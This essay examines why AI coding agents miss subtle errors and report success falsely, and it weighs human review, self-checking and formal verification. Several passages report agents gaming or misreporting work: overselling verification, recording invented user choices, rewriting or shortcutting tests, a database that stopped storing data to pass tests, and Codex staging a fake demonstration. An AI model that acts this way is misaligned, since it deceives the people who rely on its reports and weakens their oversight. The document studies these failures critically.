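# Why AI coding agents miss their own subtle errors, and whether people must find them

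## What a subtle error is and how an agent comes to report success

An AI coding agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task done. A person describes the task in ordinary language and gets back software and a short report, in which the agent usually claims success. Sometimes the claim is false, and the agent's own checks missed the mistake. People who build and study agents disagree about why this happens and whether a person has to find the mistake.

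### A refund one dollar short

Suppose a company sells a 30-day plan for $30 and refunds customers who cancel $1 for each unused day. The company counts the day of cancellation as unused, so a customer who cancels on day 10 has used nine days and should get $21 back for the remaining 21. That rule is part of the *specification*, which is what the software should do, whether someone has written it down or only knows it.

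An agent receives a request to add refunds for unused days. It then does roughly this:

1. It searches the project for the billing code and reads it.
2. It decides how to count. The request leaves open whether the day of cancellation is used or unused, and the agent takes it as used. Ten days gone, twenty left.
3. It writes a function that subtracts the cancellation day from 30 and pays a dollar for each day that remains.
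4. It writes tests for the function. One of them has a customer cancel on day 10 and expects $20.
5. It runs the tests. The function returns $20, the test expects $20, and everything passes.
6. It tells the user that refunds now work, that all tests pass and that the task is complete.

The correct formula subtracts from 31, so every customer who cancels, on whatever day, loses a dollar.

The agent's set of changes is called a *patch*. In a shared project, the agent would submit the patch as a *pull request* for others to review, and a *maintainer*, a person responsible for the project, would decide whether to merge it. The maintainer would see short, readable code, passing tests and a confident summary.

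The safeguard failed at step 4. A test pairs an input with an expected result, and the *test oracle* is whatever determines which result is correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of the research literature, explains that good oracles are hard to produce because they have to capture the intended design, not just what the code currently does. The refund agent could have worked out $20 from its own reading of the request, or it could have run the new function and copied the output into the test. Either way, the code and the test share the same misreading, so their agreement is no evidence that the code follows the company's rule.

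Older tests written by people would have been more useful here because they reflect what the developers intended, as *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out. The agent's own test may even do harm. A test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and also covers it, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). Anyone who judges tests by whether they pass and how much code they run will therefore rate this one highly.

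### How the loop ends

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model outputs either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model outputs a message and no further tool call, which is the only condition for the work to count as done.

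Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to that company's agent, lists verifying results as the third phase of the loop, after gathering context and taking action. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code, and run the tests again. But the model chooses how much to verify. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in ordinary use the loop stops when Claude, the model, judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". In a stricter mode, the user sets a goal, and a separate evaluator model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to stop. How much this helps depends on the goal. If the goal were "all tests pass", the refund agent would still stop where it did before.

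The loop is good at fixing errors that produce a message. If the refund code had asked the database for a field that does not exist, the program would have crashed, the error message would have gone into the prompt, and the model would probably have fixed the code next. The $20 refund produces no such message. It is a *subtle error*, a mistake that passes every check the agent ran, so the work looks finished. Whether an error is subtle depends on the checks as much as on the code. If a maintainer had left a test that expects $21, the same wrong formula would have failed at step 5.

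Some errors show no sign when they happen and become visible only when it is too late to help. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a project folder under version control. At step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without printing anything. Because it saw no error message, the agent assumed the command had worked and built the entire site in the wrong place. The mistake did not show until step 23, when the version-control program could not record the work because there was no repository there.

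Such long delays were common in the study. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble, where there was one, came at about step 16. The most frequent trigger, behind 31% of the failures, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. The refund agent's reading of "unused" was one such assumption.

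Zhao and colleagues also tested how well an observer can detect failures from behaviour alone. A second model read the opening part of a run and judged whether it had already gone wrong beyond recovery. Some failures were what they call "self-revealing", meaning they showed in the behaviour itself. When the problem lay in the computing environment, the observer caught 38% of cases with only the name of the task, and 42% when it also had the task's requirements. Other failures were "specification-relative", recognizable only by comparison with the requirement they violate. When an agent had ignored a stated requirement, the observer caught 3% of cases without the requirements and 22% with them. For false premises, the figures were 15% and 32%. Even with the requirements, the observer missed most failures. The runs come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may well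 do better, but they would still need a source for requirements such as the refund rule.

### Four histories behind one message

An agent can come to submit a wrong patch and report "task complete" in at least four ways. The patch and the message alone do not show which one occurred.

The agent may not know that its work is wrong. It tested what it thought was worth testing, the results matched its interpretation, and it would defend the $20 figure if asked.

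Or the agent may not have checked. Perhaps it never opened the policy file that states the company's convention, or it wrote the tests and never ran them. If only the billing manager knows the convention, the agent could not have found it by searching the project and would have had to ask a person.

The agent may also have overstated what it checked, for example by running tests on a single function and reporting that it had verified refunds from end to end. This is a fault in the report, and it can occur whether the code is good or bad.

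Finally, the agent may deceive on purpose. It finds the policy and runs a test that checks for the correct $21. The test fails because the code returns $20, so the agent changes the expected figure to $20 and reports that refunds follow the policy.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, includes a detailed rubric for making some of these distinctions. Its term for overstatement is "overselling". An agent oversells if a user who reads only its messages would think the work went better than it did, even though the accurate information was in the agent's own logs. This includes claiming certainty about something the agent could not verify, leaving out errors that appeared in its output, and reporting work it never did. In one worked example, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the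 agent had never seen it. Under the rubric, this counts as overselling, but it is a close call and a mild case.

The refund agent meets this standard, even though the customer is still a dollar short. It ran the tests and reported that they passed. A more accurate report would have required knowledge that the agent lacked, and lacking it is expressly excused under the rubric.

Intent is harder to establish than overstatement. The rubric's clearest sign of it is an agent noting in its reasoning that a claim is false, then asserting the claim in a message anyway. The rubric also treats pure invention as serious when the logs don't show what the agent believed. In another of its examples, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to questions meant for the user, and after each one the agent recorded a specific choice the user had supposedly made.

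There is some evidence that not knowing and dishonesty are separate problems with separate remedies. For *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" of where it had fallen short of its instructions, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. When the model broke an instruction and failed to confess, the cause was almost always real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that confessions fail more often after genuine confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. A model can confess to a shortcut it knows it took, but not to a $20 refund it wrongly believes is correct. These were small, early experiments on a single model, but they suggest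 that a more candid agent would still make subtle errors and report success on them in good faith.

The main subject is therefore agents that do not know their work contains an error and agents that have not checked. Overstatement and deception also matter, mainly because the user receives the same patch and the same message in those cases.

### What subtle errors look like in real code

In *Why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026), DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, introduces its study of such errors. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an agent and judging the result by using it, without reading the code. The lab built more than 15 applications this way with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), recorded every failure, and sorted the hundreds it found into nine patterns. It judged error handling and business logic to be the most serious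 and common patterns.

Error handling is how a program deals with *exceptions*, the signals it raises when an operation fails. An exception halts the program unless the code catches it. Catching one is good practice if the code then retries the operation or tells the user what went wrong. The agents in the study often caught the exception and did almost nothing with it. In a journal app, a user clicks a button to generate a summary and the request fails on the server. The agent's code catches the error and writes it to the developer console, a log that ordinary users never open, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…". In a similar case, which DAPLab files under faulty connections to outside services, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key. Every request failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence ("Today was a good day…") in place of the summary. The stock sentence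 is worse for the user, who might at least suspect a problem if the message were stuck. Both versions pass if the agent checks only that the app runs without crashing.

The lab attributes the failures to agents prioritizing code that runs over code that is correct. This explanation fits the failures, but listing them does not establish their cause.

Business logic means an organization's own rules, such as those for prices, permissions and refunds. In the lab's example, a shop takes 10% off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40, but the agent wrote code that takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. With a $50 coat and a $30 shirt in the cart, the customer should pay $72, but the app charges $75. With only the coat, both rules give $45, so a test that uses one expensive item would pass and miss the error.

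The remaining patterns are layouts that do not match the request, mishandled application state, database mistakes, security holes, duplicated code, and confusion about how a larger codebase fits together. Not all of them are subtle. The lab's example of a layout failure is a calendar that shows its days in a single vertical line, which anyone would notice. DAPLab goes too far when it contrasts the visible bugs of traditional software with the silent bugs of vibe coding, since human programmers also write silent bugs, such as miscounted days. The study is good evidence that these errors occur across leading tools but weak evidence of how often, because the lab chose its own applications and published no count for each pattern.

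*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled follow-up from the same lab, gave identical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial tool Lovable, had each build four applications in four stages, and compared the results with expectations written down beforehand. It found 23 distinct failures in which the interface looked functional but the behaviour was wrong, with at least one in every application and every system. All three systems built image galleries that stored a user's favourites by position in the list, so after a reload the saved favourites pointed to different pictures. When a later request changed the task board into a whiteboard, all three also dropped an earlier rule that a task could not go straight from "not started" to "finished".

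In one of their examples, a shopper enters a promotional code, and a program only a few lines long reads the cart total, multiplies it by 0.8 and displays "Discount applied!" but never saves or shows the new total. The shopper pays full price, even though each line does something sensible and the message is reassuring.

Errors like the refund often begin with a gap in the request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and agents. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left something consequential open and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got a single page that scrolls endlessly. The data include only failures that a developer noticed and complained about, so errors as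 subtle as the refund are mostly missing.

### Ratings that sort the work and ratings that do not

An agent that cannot find its mistake might still have some sense of how likely it is to have made one. The agent, or a second model reviewing its work, can estimate the probability that a patch is correct, such as 90%. The usefulness of these estimates depends on two separate properties.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches it rates at 80% are right. *Overconfidence* is one kind of miscalibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. Some agents in the paper's tests predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate right work from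 wrong.

Two reviewers rate ten patches, five of which are right. Reviewer A gives every patch a 90% chance of being right. Reviewer B gives the five right ones 95% and the five wrong ones 85%. Both reviewers average 90%, but only half the patches are right, so both are overconfident by 40 points.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Five right and five wrong patches make 25 such pairs. A's ratings tie in every pair, so its AUROC is 12.5 out of 25, or 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. B rates the right patch higher in all 25 pairs, so its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. If B had rated one of the wrong patches at 97%, that patch would outrank all five right ones, and B's AUROC would drop to 20 out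 of 25, or 0.8.

| | Right patches | Wrong patches | Average rating | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| Reviewer B | 95% | 85% | 90% | 40 points | 1.0 |
| Reviewer A, corrected | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |

The difference matters when someone wants to reduce human review. Kaddour and colleagues describe the obvious scheme, which accepts patches with high ratings without review and sends those with low ratings to a human. With B, a cutoff of 90% sends exactly the five wrong patches to the human, while with A, no cutoff does better than picking patches at random.

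Calibrating A's ratings does not help it tell right patches from wrong ones. Anyone who knows that half of A's patches fail can replace each 90% with 50%, as in the last row of the table. A is then perfectly calibrated but no more useful. *Expected calibration error*, a common score in this research, can even give the more useful reviewer a worse result. It groups the patches by rating, takes the gap between rating and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. A has one group, with a gap of 40 points. B has a gap of 5 points on the right patches (95% against 100%) and 85 points on the wrong ones (85% against 0%), so its average is 45 points and it scores worse than A.

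The same thing happens in practice. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on training a small agent to estimate its chances of success in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to its success rate of about 6% per step, and its calibration scores improved. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The evidence that it also learned something about which attempts would fail is a smaller rise in its AUROC.

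Even B's ratings can't be used on their own, because no one can tell from 95 and 85 alone that 90 separates correct patches from incorrect ones. Someone must first establish which of B's earlier patches were correct, and for a patch like the refund, that requires knowing how the company counts the day of cancellation.

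## Three views on who should find the errors

A refund formula that pays a dollar too little stays in use until someone or something compares it with what the company wanted. People who work with coding agents disagree about who should make that comparison. Some say it has to be a person. Others say the agent could do it but usually doesn't because nothing pushes it to. A third group would rely on checks outside the agent's control, such as hidden tests and mathematical proofs, and stop reading the code. These groups overlap, and people move between them. Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about agents, argued in December 2025 that developers must see code work for themselves. By August 2026, he thought that reading every line was never the best way to check code.

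### A person who knows what was wanted

In 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said at Sequoia's AI Ascent that "coding is solved". *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners* (Studdert, 2026) reports that Cherny had written no code by hand that year and was shipping dozens of pull requests a day from a phone.

Ewerlöf (2026), a developer who also builds products on language models, attacks this kind of claim in *Coding is NOT solved*. Ewerlöf attributes agents' apparent success to the loop, which runs until most errors are "solved or hidden". From the outside, a hidden error looks the same as a solved one. Ewerlöf adds that people who don't read the output tend to be the most confident in it.

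Ewerlöf also argues that a person has to answer for the software, because nobody can fine an AI system or send it to prison. That person needs to understand the software to take responsibility for it and to repair it when it fails. This is a good reason for someone to own each release, but a weaker reason to think that the owner will catch the mistake, since a company is just as accountable for a wrong formula when three careful reviewers have approved it.

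ploeh blog's *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026) has more to say about detection. It asks how anyone knows that a test is right, given that a test is also code. The traditional answer is to write the test before the feature exists and watch it fail. The developer has made a prediction that could have turned out wrong, so the test has earned some trust. An agent that writes tests for finished code skips this experiment, and a row of passes then shows very little. Suppose, the essay continues, that the model wrote machine code, which its user cannot read, and then supplied a program that reported successful tests. The user could not tell that program from one that only imitates a test run. Without human engagement, the essay concludes, tests are "mere ceremony".

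Watching a test fail would not have caught the refund error, though. The agent's test would have failed before the function existed and passed afterwards, and it would have expected $20 both times. Only a reader who knew how the company counts days could have objected to that amount. The strongest case for human checking therefore rests on what people know about the software's purpose, and it would hold even if agents read code better than people do.

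Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. Gorman, who trains developers, describes each step of an agent's run with two numbers. C is the probability that the model makes no error at that step, and P is the probability that some check catches an error before it spreads. A step comes out right if the model made no error or a check caught the one it made, so the reliability of a step is

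R = C + (1 − C) × P

If R is the chance that a step leaves no uncaught error, and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of n steps leaves none is R to the power n. If the model is right 99% of the time and the checks catch 90% of its errors, R is 99.9%, which Gorman considers far better than the vast majority of development teams have ever achieved. At that rate, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, the checks would have to catch 99% of the model's errors.

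Gorman expects that to take a lot of work. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means removing nine in ten of the remaining errors, and Gorman writes that people who have built high-integrity software know this takes as much work as reaching 90% did. Getting to 99.9% takes as much work again. Once runs are long enough, improving the checks takes more work than the extra autonomy is worth, and Gorman suspects that the best balance still has a human in the loop.

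The formula applies whether a person, the agent or a proof checker does the checking, and the three camps are in effect arguing about which of them raises P most for the money. Because the formula assumes independence, it underestimates an agent that notices its mistake twenty steps later and overestimates an agent that has misread the task, whose later checks repeat the misreading.

These writers ask for more than a glance at the code. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, requires two steps. The developer first tests the change by hand, by putting the system into a known state, exercising the change and checking the result. The developer then adds an automated test that fails if the change is removed. Willison was criticizing engineers who submit huge untested patches and leave reviewers to prove that they work. Gorman, in SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on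 the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), recommends established practices such as writing tests first and continuously merging and reviewing work. The ploeh essay suggests that people write the tests and let the model write the code, though it says few are likely to, since most programmers dislike writing tests.

They don't want people to read everything, either. Ewerlöf exempts personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation whose results a person can easily check. For other software, the effort should depend on the risk, rising with the number of users and falling where a failure stays contained or shows up quickly.

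They predict that code nobody reads will decay. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues that the effects of bad architecture take months or years to appear, so no measurement can reveal them in time. Experienced engineers notice the problems earlier, through an intuition that Nedelcu does not believe anyone can turn into a list of rules. If so, no automatic check can replace their judgment. Advocates of automatic checking deny both that unread code will decay and that intuition is needed.

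### The agent, if something makes it look

The case for self-checking is that agents have the ability to find their errors but don't use it, much as writers who proofread a page straight after finishing it often miss a repeated word that is obvious the next morning. By default, an agent judges its work in the conversation where it produced it, which is called *own-context review*. In *fresh-context review*, the model instead sees the patch in a new conversation, as if someone else had supplied it. A further change, *adversarial review*, is to ask the model for faults instead of asking whether the work is correct.

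Some research supports this view. Kaddour and colleagues got their best-calibrated ratings from prompts that framed the assessment as a search for bugs. OpenAI's confessions experiment also revealed shortcuts the model had recognized, but it was much less effective at revealing mistakes the model had not detected.

The ability might also lie idle because of how models are trained. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, finds the tests that agents write by default close to worthless. A compiler engineer quoted there says the tests are thorough enough to get a feature past human review, but that models lack the adversarial habit of asking what would happen if a user did something odd. Luu asked why and was told that models acquire skills from training environments that people build for particular tasks, and that the market for these environments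 is thin. If so, agents test poorly because of what the laboratories have trained them for, and the laboratories could fix it. Luu makes clear that this explanation is hearsay, but it is plausible and hopeful.

Developers who want to use this ability now try to make checking part of the agent's work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, advises teams to put less effort into reviewing every line and more into checks that the agent can run itself. One such check simulates a whole user journey. Another specifies something that must never happen and generates thousands of inputs to try to trigger it. When the agent is replacing an old system, it can feed random inputs to both versions and compare the results. Teams long skipped such checks because they took too much work to write, but agents have made writing them easy.

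For questions that no program can settle, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a requirement holds, Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes a written procedure:

1. The agent answers the question as well as it can.
2. It saves an evidence file that lists the inputs it relied on and explains its reasoning.
3. Whenever the project changes, an ordinary program confirms that the file exists and that the listed inputs are still accurate. If an input has changed, the check fails and the agent has to think again.
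4. From time to time, other agents reread the reasoning, even if no input has changed, and look for what the original agent missed.

The program in step 3 cannot judge the reasoning, so the agents in step 4 do that. Matsakis expects them to do better over time because models improve, or just because two runs of the same model differ. A refund agent that followed the procedure might have written down its assumption that the day of cancellation counts as used. The assumption would still be wrong, but a later reader could question it.

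Luu has had good results from giving several agents different "personas" and from adding contrarian ones. But simple instructions may not be enough. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu set out to compare 26 ways of prompting an agent to write a compression program, among them "Use test-driven development" and "Make no mistakes". Before seeing the results, Luu guessed that the instruction to write tests first would underperform, but with only 55% confidence, partly because an agent told to use a technique might not really use it.

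None of these writers would treat the agent's judgement as final. Osmani says that a human is still responsible for what ships, and Matsakis observes that agents "love to take shortcuts". But only advocates of self-checking predict that the same model, given the same patch and no new information, will find errors it had just missed if someone changes the prompt. Advocates of human checking expect this to fail wherever the model missed an error because it didn't know what the user wanted. Advocates of machinery doubt that a model's judgement of its own work is very reliable under any prompt.

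### Machinery outside the agent's control

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. In this method, called *formal verification*, someone writes down, in a mathematical language, a property that the code must have. A proof then shows that the code has this property for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

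The obstacle has always been the amount of work the proofs take, which made it cheaper to live with the bugs in most software. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that language models would remove this obstacle and bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that the model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because if it invents a false step in a proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Developers could then state the properties they want and ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

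Part of this has happened. Kleppmann wrote that experts still had to guide the models, but by October 2026 Matsakis was describing a model left to work on a theorem in Lean, a language for checked proofs, as "quite adept". *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression project with a checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any file returns exactly the original. Compression suits the method unusually well because its most important requirement can be stated in one short sentence.

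Few companies can state their requirements so neatly. StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access what inside a company, took a different approach. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company set up a team of three in July 2025 and ruled that people must neither write nor review code.

The team first relied on tests, but the agents soon found ways to pass them without writing correct code. An agent can pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true". It can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is in the same codebase. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team measures *satisfaction* rather than pass or fail, meaning the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios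 that would probably satisfy the user.

To run scenarios at scale, the team built imitations of the outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Okta, a service for managing logins. Simulated users could then try thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause in the real services. Agents wrote the imitations too. Willison, who had visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. They also had to make each imitation fully compatible with the popular client libraries that programs use to talk to the real service. This requirement was useful because those libraries existed before the agents started and did not depend on the agents' reading of the documentation.

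McCarthy's essay is a company's account of its own method, and it gives no count of the errors that reached customers. It suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month and finds off-putting. McCarthy's boldest claim is that since late 2024, long runs by agents have begun to "compound correctness rather than error", whereas Gorman calculates that they compound error.

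The best argument from experience is older than coding agents. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, which designed processors for personal computers. Centaur had no code review by default and almost no handwritten tests. About 1,000 machines ran day and night. Most generated new random tests, a method called *fuzzing* or randomized testing, and the rest repeated tests that had once found a bug. Luu says customers encountered fewer than one significant bug a year, far fewer than at any software company Luu has known that relies on review. Luu argues that people who call unreviewed code too risky are usually defending a process that ships many more bugs.

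Luu's account is a recollection of one firm, Centaur, which employed about 20 test engineers and about 20 designers. Luu thinks the dedicated testers were probably its biggest difference from an ordinary software company. Centaur had done away with reading code, but half its engineers still worked full time on finding errors.

If this reasoning is correct, software that nobody has read can be more reliable than software that people have reviewed line by line.

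### How the camps answer one another

The most common objection to human review is the volume of code. Luu points out that one person with agents can now produce more code than ten people can read. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and doubts that anyone carefully reads eight times as much.

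People also miss errors in the code they do read. The ploeh essay insists on human engagement, but acknowledges that its author has approved code after careful reading and later found defects in it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that AI code is even harder to review, for two reasons that both apply to the refund: models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, and people tend to check less carefully when they trust an automated system.

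A more ambitious reply is that people shouldn't be looking at the code. In *What does it mean to understand what we built?*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees that people should understand their software but thinks they should understand its properties rather than its code. One such property, which no single line of code contains, is that a database never shows a user results from an incomplete transaction. Some failures appear only when all the parts run together under load, and Brooker thinks it generally hopeless to predict them by reading the code. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-critical program for analysing shell commands. Stannard doesn't read its code and doesn't know the command languages thoroughly enough to have modelled them in full, so the person responsible for the program could not supply the knowledge that human review depends on.

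Willison began on the other side and changed position under these pressures. Willison (2026) admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* to no longer reviewing every line, even in production software, and to feeling guilty about it. Willison compares using agents to relying on another team's service in a large company, where people don't read the code until something breaks. The comparison is uncomfortable because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Each success also makes it easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. By August, Willison (2026) wrote that "eyeballing every line" had never been the most effective way to validate a change, and that the essential skill was to verify it confidently by whatever means.

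Advocates of human checking can accept most of this and still reply that their opponents' methods need people to decide what the code should do. Kleppmann concedes that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part will be making sure the specification covers the properties that matter. StrongDM says that humans define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints on it. Even a valid proof of the refund formula would not reveal that the agent had misread "unused" if the specification contained the same misreading.

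*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a starker case from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. An agent made a simple database much faster, and the database passed its tests. The agent had detected a pattern in the test data, so its program calculated the expected answers and no longer stored anything. Nobody had written down that a database must store data. Stoica and colleagues call this the *requirement gap*, the difference between what people want and what they write. The predictable test data were an example of the *model gap*, the difference between test conditions and real use.

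Kleppmann answers that this is still progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. That seems right, since a person checking one page of requirements has a better chance of finding an error than one checking 10,000 lines of code. But the page has to contain the rule about the day of cancellation, and someone has to notice if it doesn't.

The same model, or a closely related one, often writes the code and judges it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes this its main technical objection to StrongDM. It argues that a human tester is useful because testers bring different assumptions and oversights from the programmer's. Two models may have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same cases, so the second check adds less than it seems to. Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from tailoring its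 code to them, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the judge shares. The objection applies wherever a model decides what counts as right, but not to a proof checker, which applies fixed rules, or to a fuzzer that only detects crashes.

It applies even more strongly when agents check their own work. In mid-2025 Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change, reported that a test confirmed it, and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had staged the whole demonstration in an artificial browser environment. Willison advises developers to make the agent prove its work before they check it themselves. Luu's experience suggests that the developers' own check is the important part. Luu still uses agents, but now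 has independent ones examine such evidence repeatedly and separately, and reports that this substantially reduces false alarms.

Advocates of self-checking also have a good answer to the machinery camp, which is that agents with better judgement would build better machinery. At StrongDM, agents built much of it. If agents are poor at imagining what could go wrong, the fuzzers they write will be poor too. Luu finds that these fuzzers miss cases that a person in a hurry would include, although they still find real bugs within minutes. Luu has not managed to build a testing loop that keeps improving without either occasional help from a person or outside signals such as customers' support tickets.

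Osmani's compromise is that every change needs some review and a person accountable for the decision to ship it, but a careful human reading of every line is only one way to inform that decision. How much more is needed depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. According to the Stanford essay, this accountability probably means little if nobody has looked at the code, and when such software fails, the people responsible may no longer know how to find out why.

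### What would decide between them

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If agents find their errors once someone changes the prompt or opens a new conversation, the easiest remedy works and much human review is redundant. If they can't detect the errors, better prompting will mostly lead them to report success at greater length. The answer may be different for a slip in the code than for a violation of a rule that only the billing manager knows.

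Almost everyone in the debate expects people to review some of the work, so teams need a way to choose which parts. They could use an agent's stated confidence if the agent gave low ratings mainly to wrong patches. Otherwise, they will have to choose by risk, as Ewerlöf does, and accept that no one will look for subtle errors in routine code.

The case for relying on tests and proofs depends on which errors they miss. If most of those errors lie in the specification, better proofs will not catch them, and what remains is the work Ewerlöf and Gorman want people to do. The Stanford objection depends on how often a second model misses the same errors as the first, which researchers can measure. A second model that misses different errors is worth paying for even if it is no better than the first.

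Gorman expects each gain in reliability to take as much effort as the one before, while McCarthy thinks agents passed a turning point in 2024. Results from successive models should favour one of these views, provided the results cover subtle errors and false reports of success as well as finished tasks.

Human review has been the standard for so long that its advocates seldom say how many errors it catches. If careful reviewers miss most subtle errors, a person may still have to be accountable for the software, but someone or something else will have to find its errors.

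## Whether agents cannot see their own errors or do not look for them

An agent may miss its own mistake because it cannot recognize it, or because it has the ability but does not use it. Rewording the prompt or starting a new conversation can help only in the second case, so the argument for self-checking depends on how many missed errors are of that kind.

### Unaided review in 2023 and now

Researchers began with the simpler question of whether models improve their answers by reviewing them, and in 2023 the results were mostly negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize the answer and answer again without outside information, a process they call *intrinsic self-correction*. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review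 and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model had the right answer. The model could therefore correct wrong answers but never spoil right ones. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the model spoiled more answers than it corrected, and its score fell to 74.7% after two rounds. A good test suite gives a coding agent something close to an answer key, but not for subtle errors.

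Newer models are better at correcting their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the exercise with five more recent models and found that, on average across the models, review helped on every benchmark. It helped most with a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the model chooses true or false for each variable so that a long formula comes out true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and review removed about 66% of the errors. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On very hard exam questions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected about 11% of its answers and spoiled 9%.

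Stav and colleagues did not test code or compare review with drawing several answers and taking the most common one. Huang's group had considered that comparison essential because review uses extra computation. The pattern is still plausible for software. Unaided review should help most with errors that are easy to confirm once the model looks at the right line, such as a loop that stops one item early. It should help least with the refund error, because nothing in the code shows how the company counts days.

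### The same error in two places

A failed review does not by itself show whether the model lacked the knowledge to catch the error or had it and did not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals. In one version, the user adds that the answer is 3, and the model responds. In the other, the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues as if it had produced those words.

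A model that corrects the user's 3 evidently knows better. If it lets the same 3 stand in its own reply, ignorance cannot be the reason. Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own errors ÷ accuracy on others' errors)

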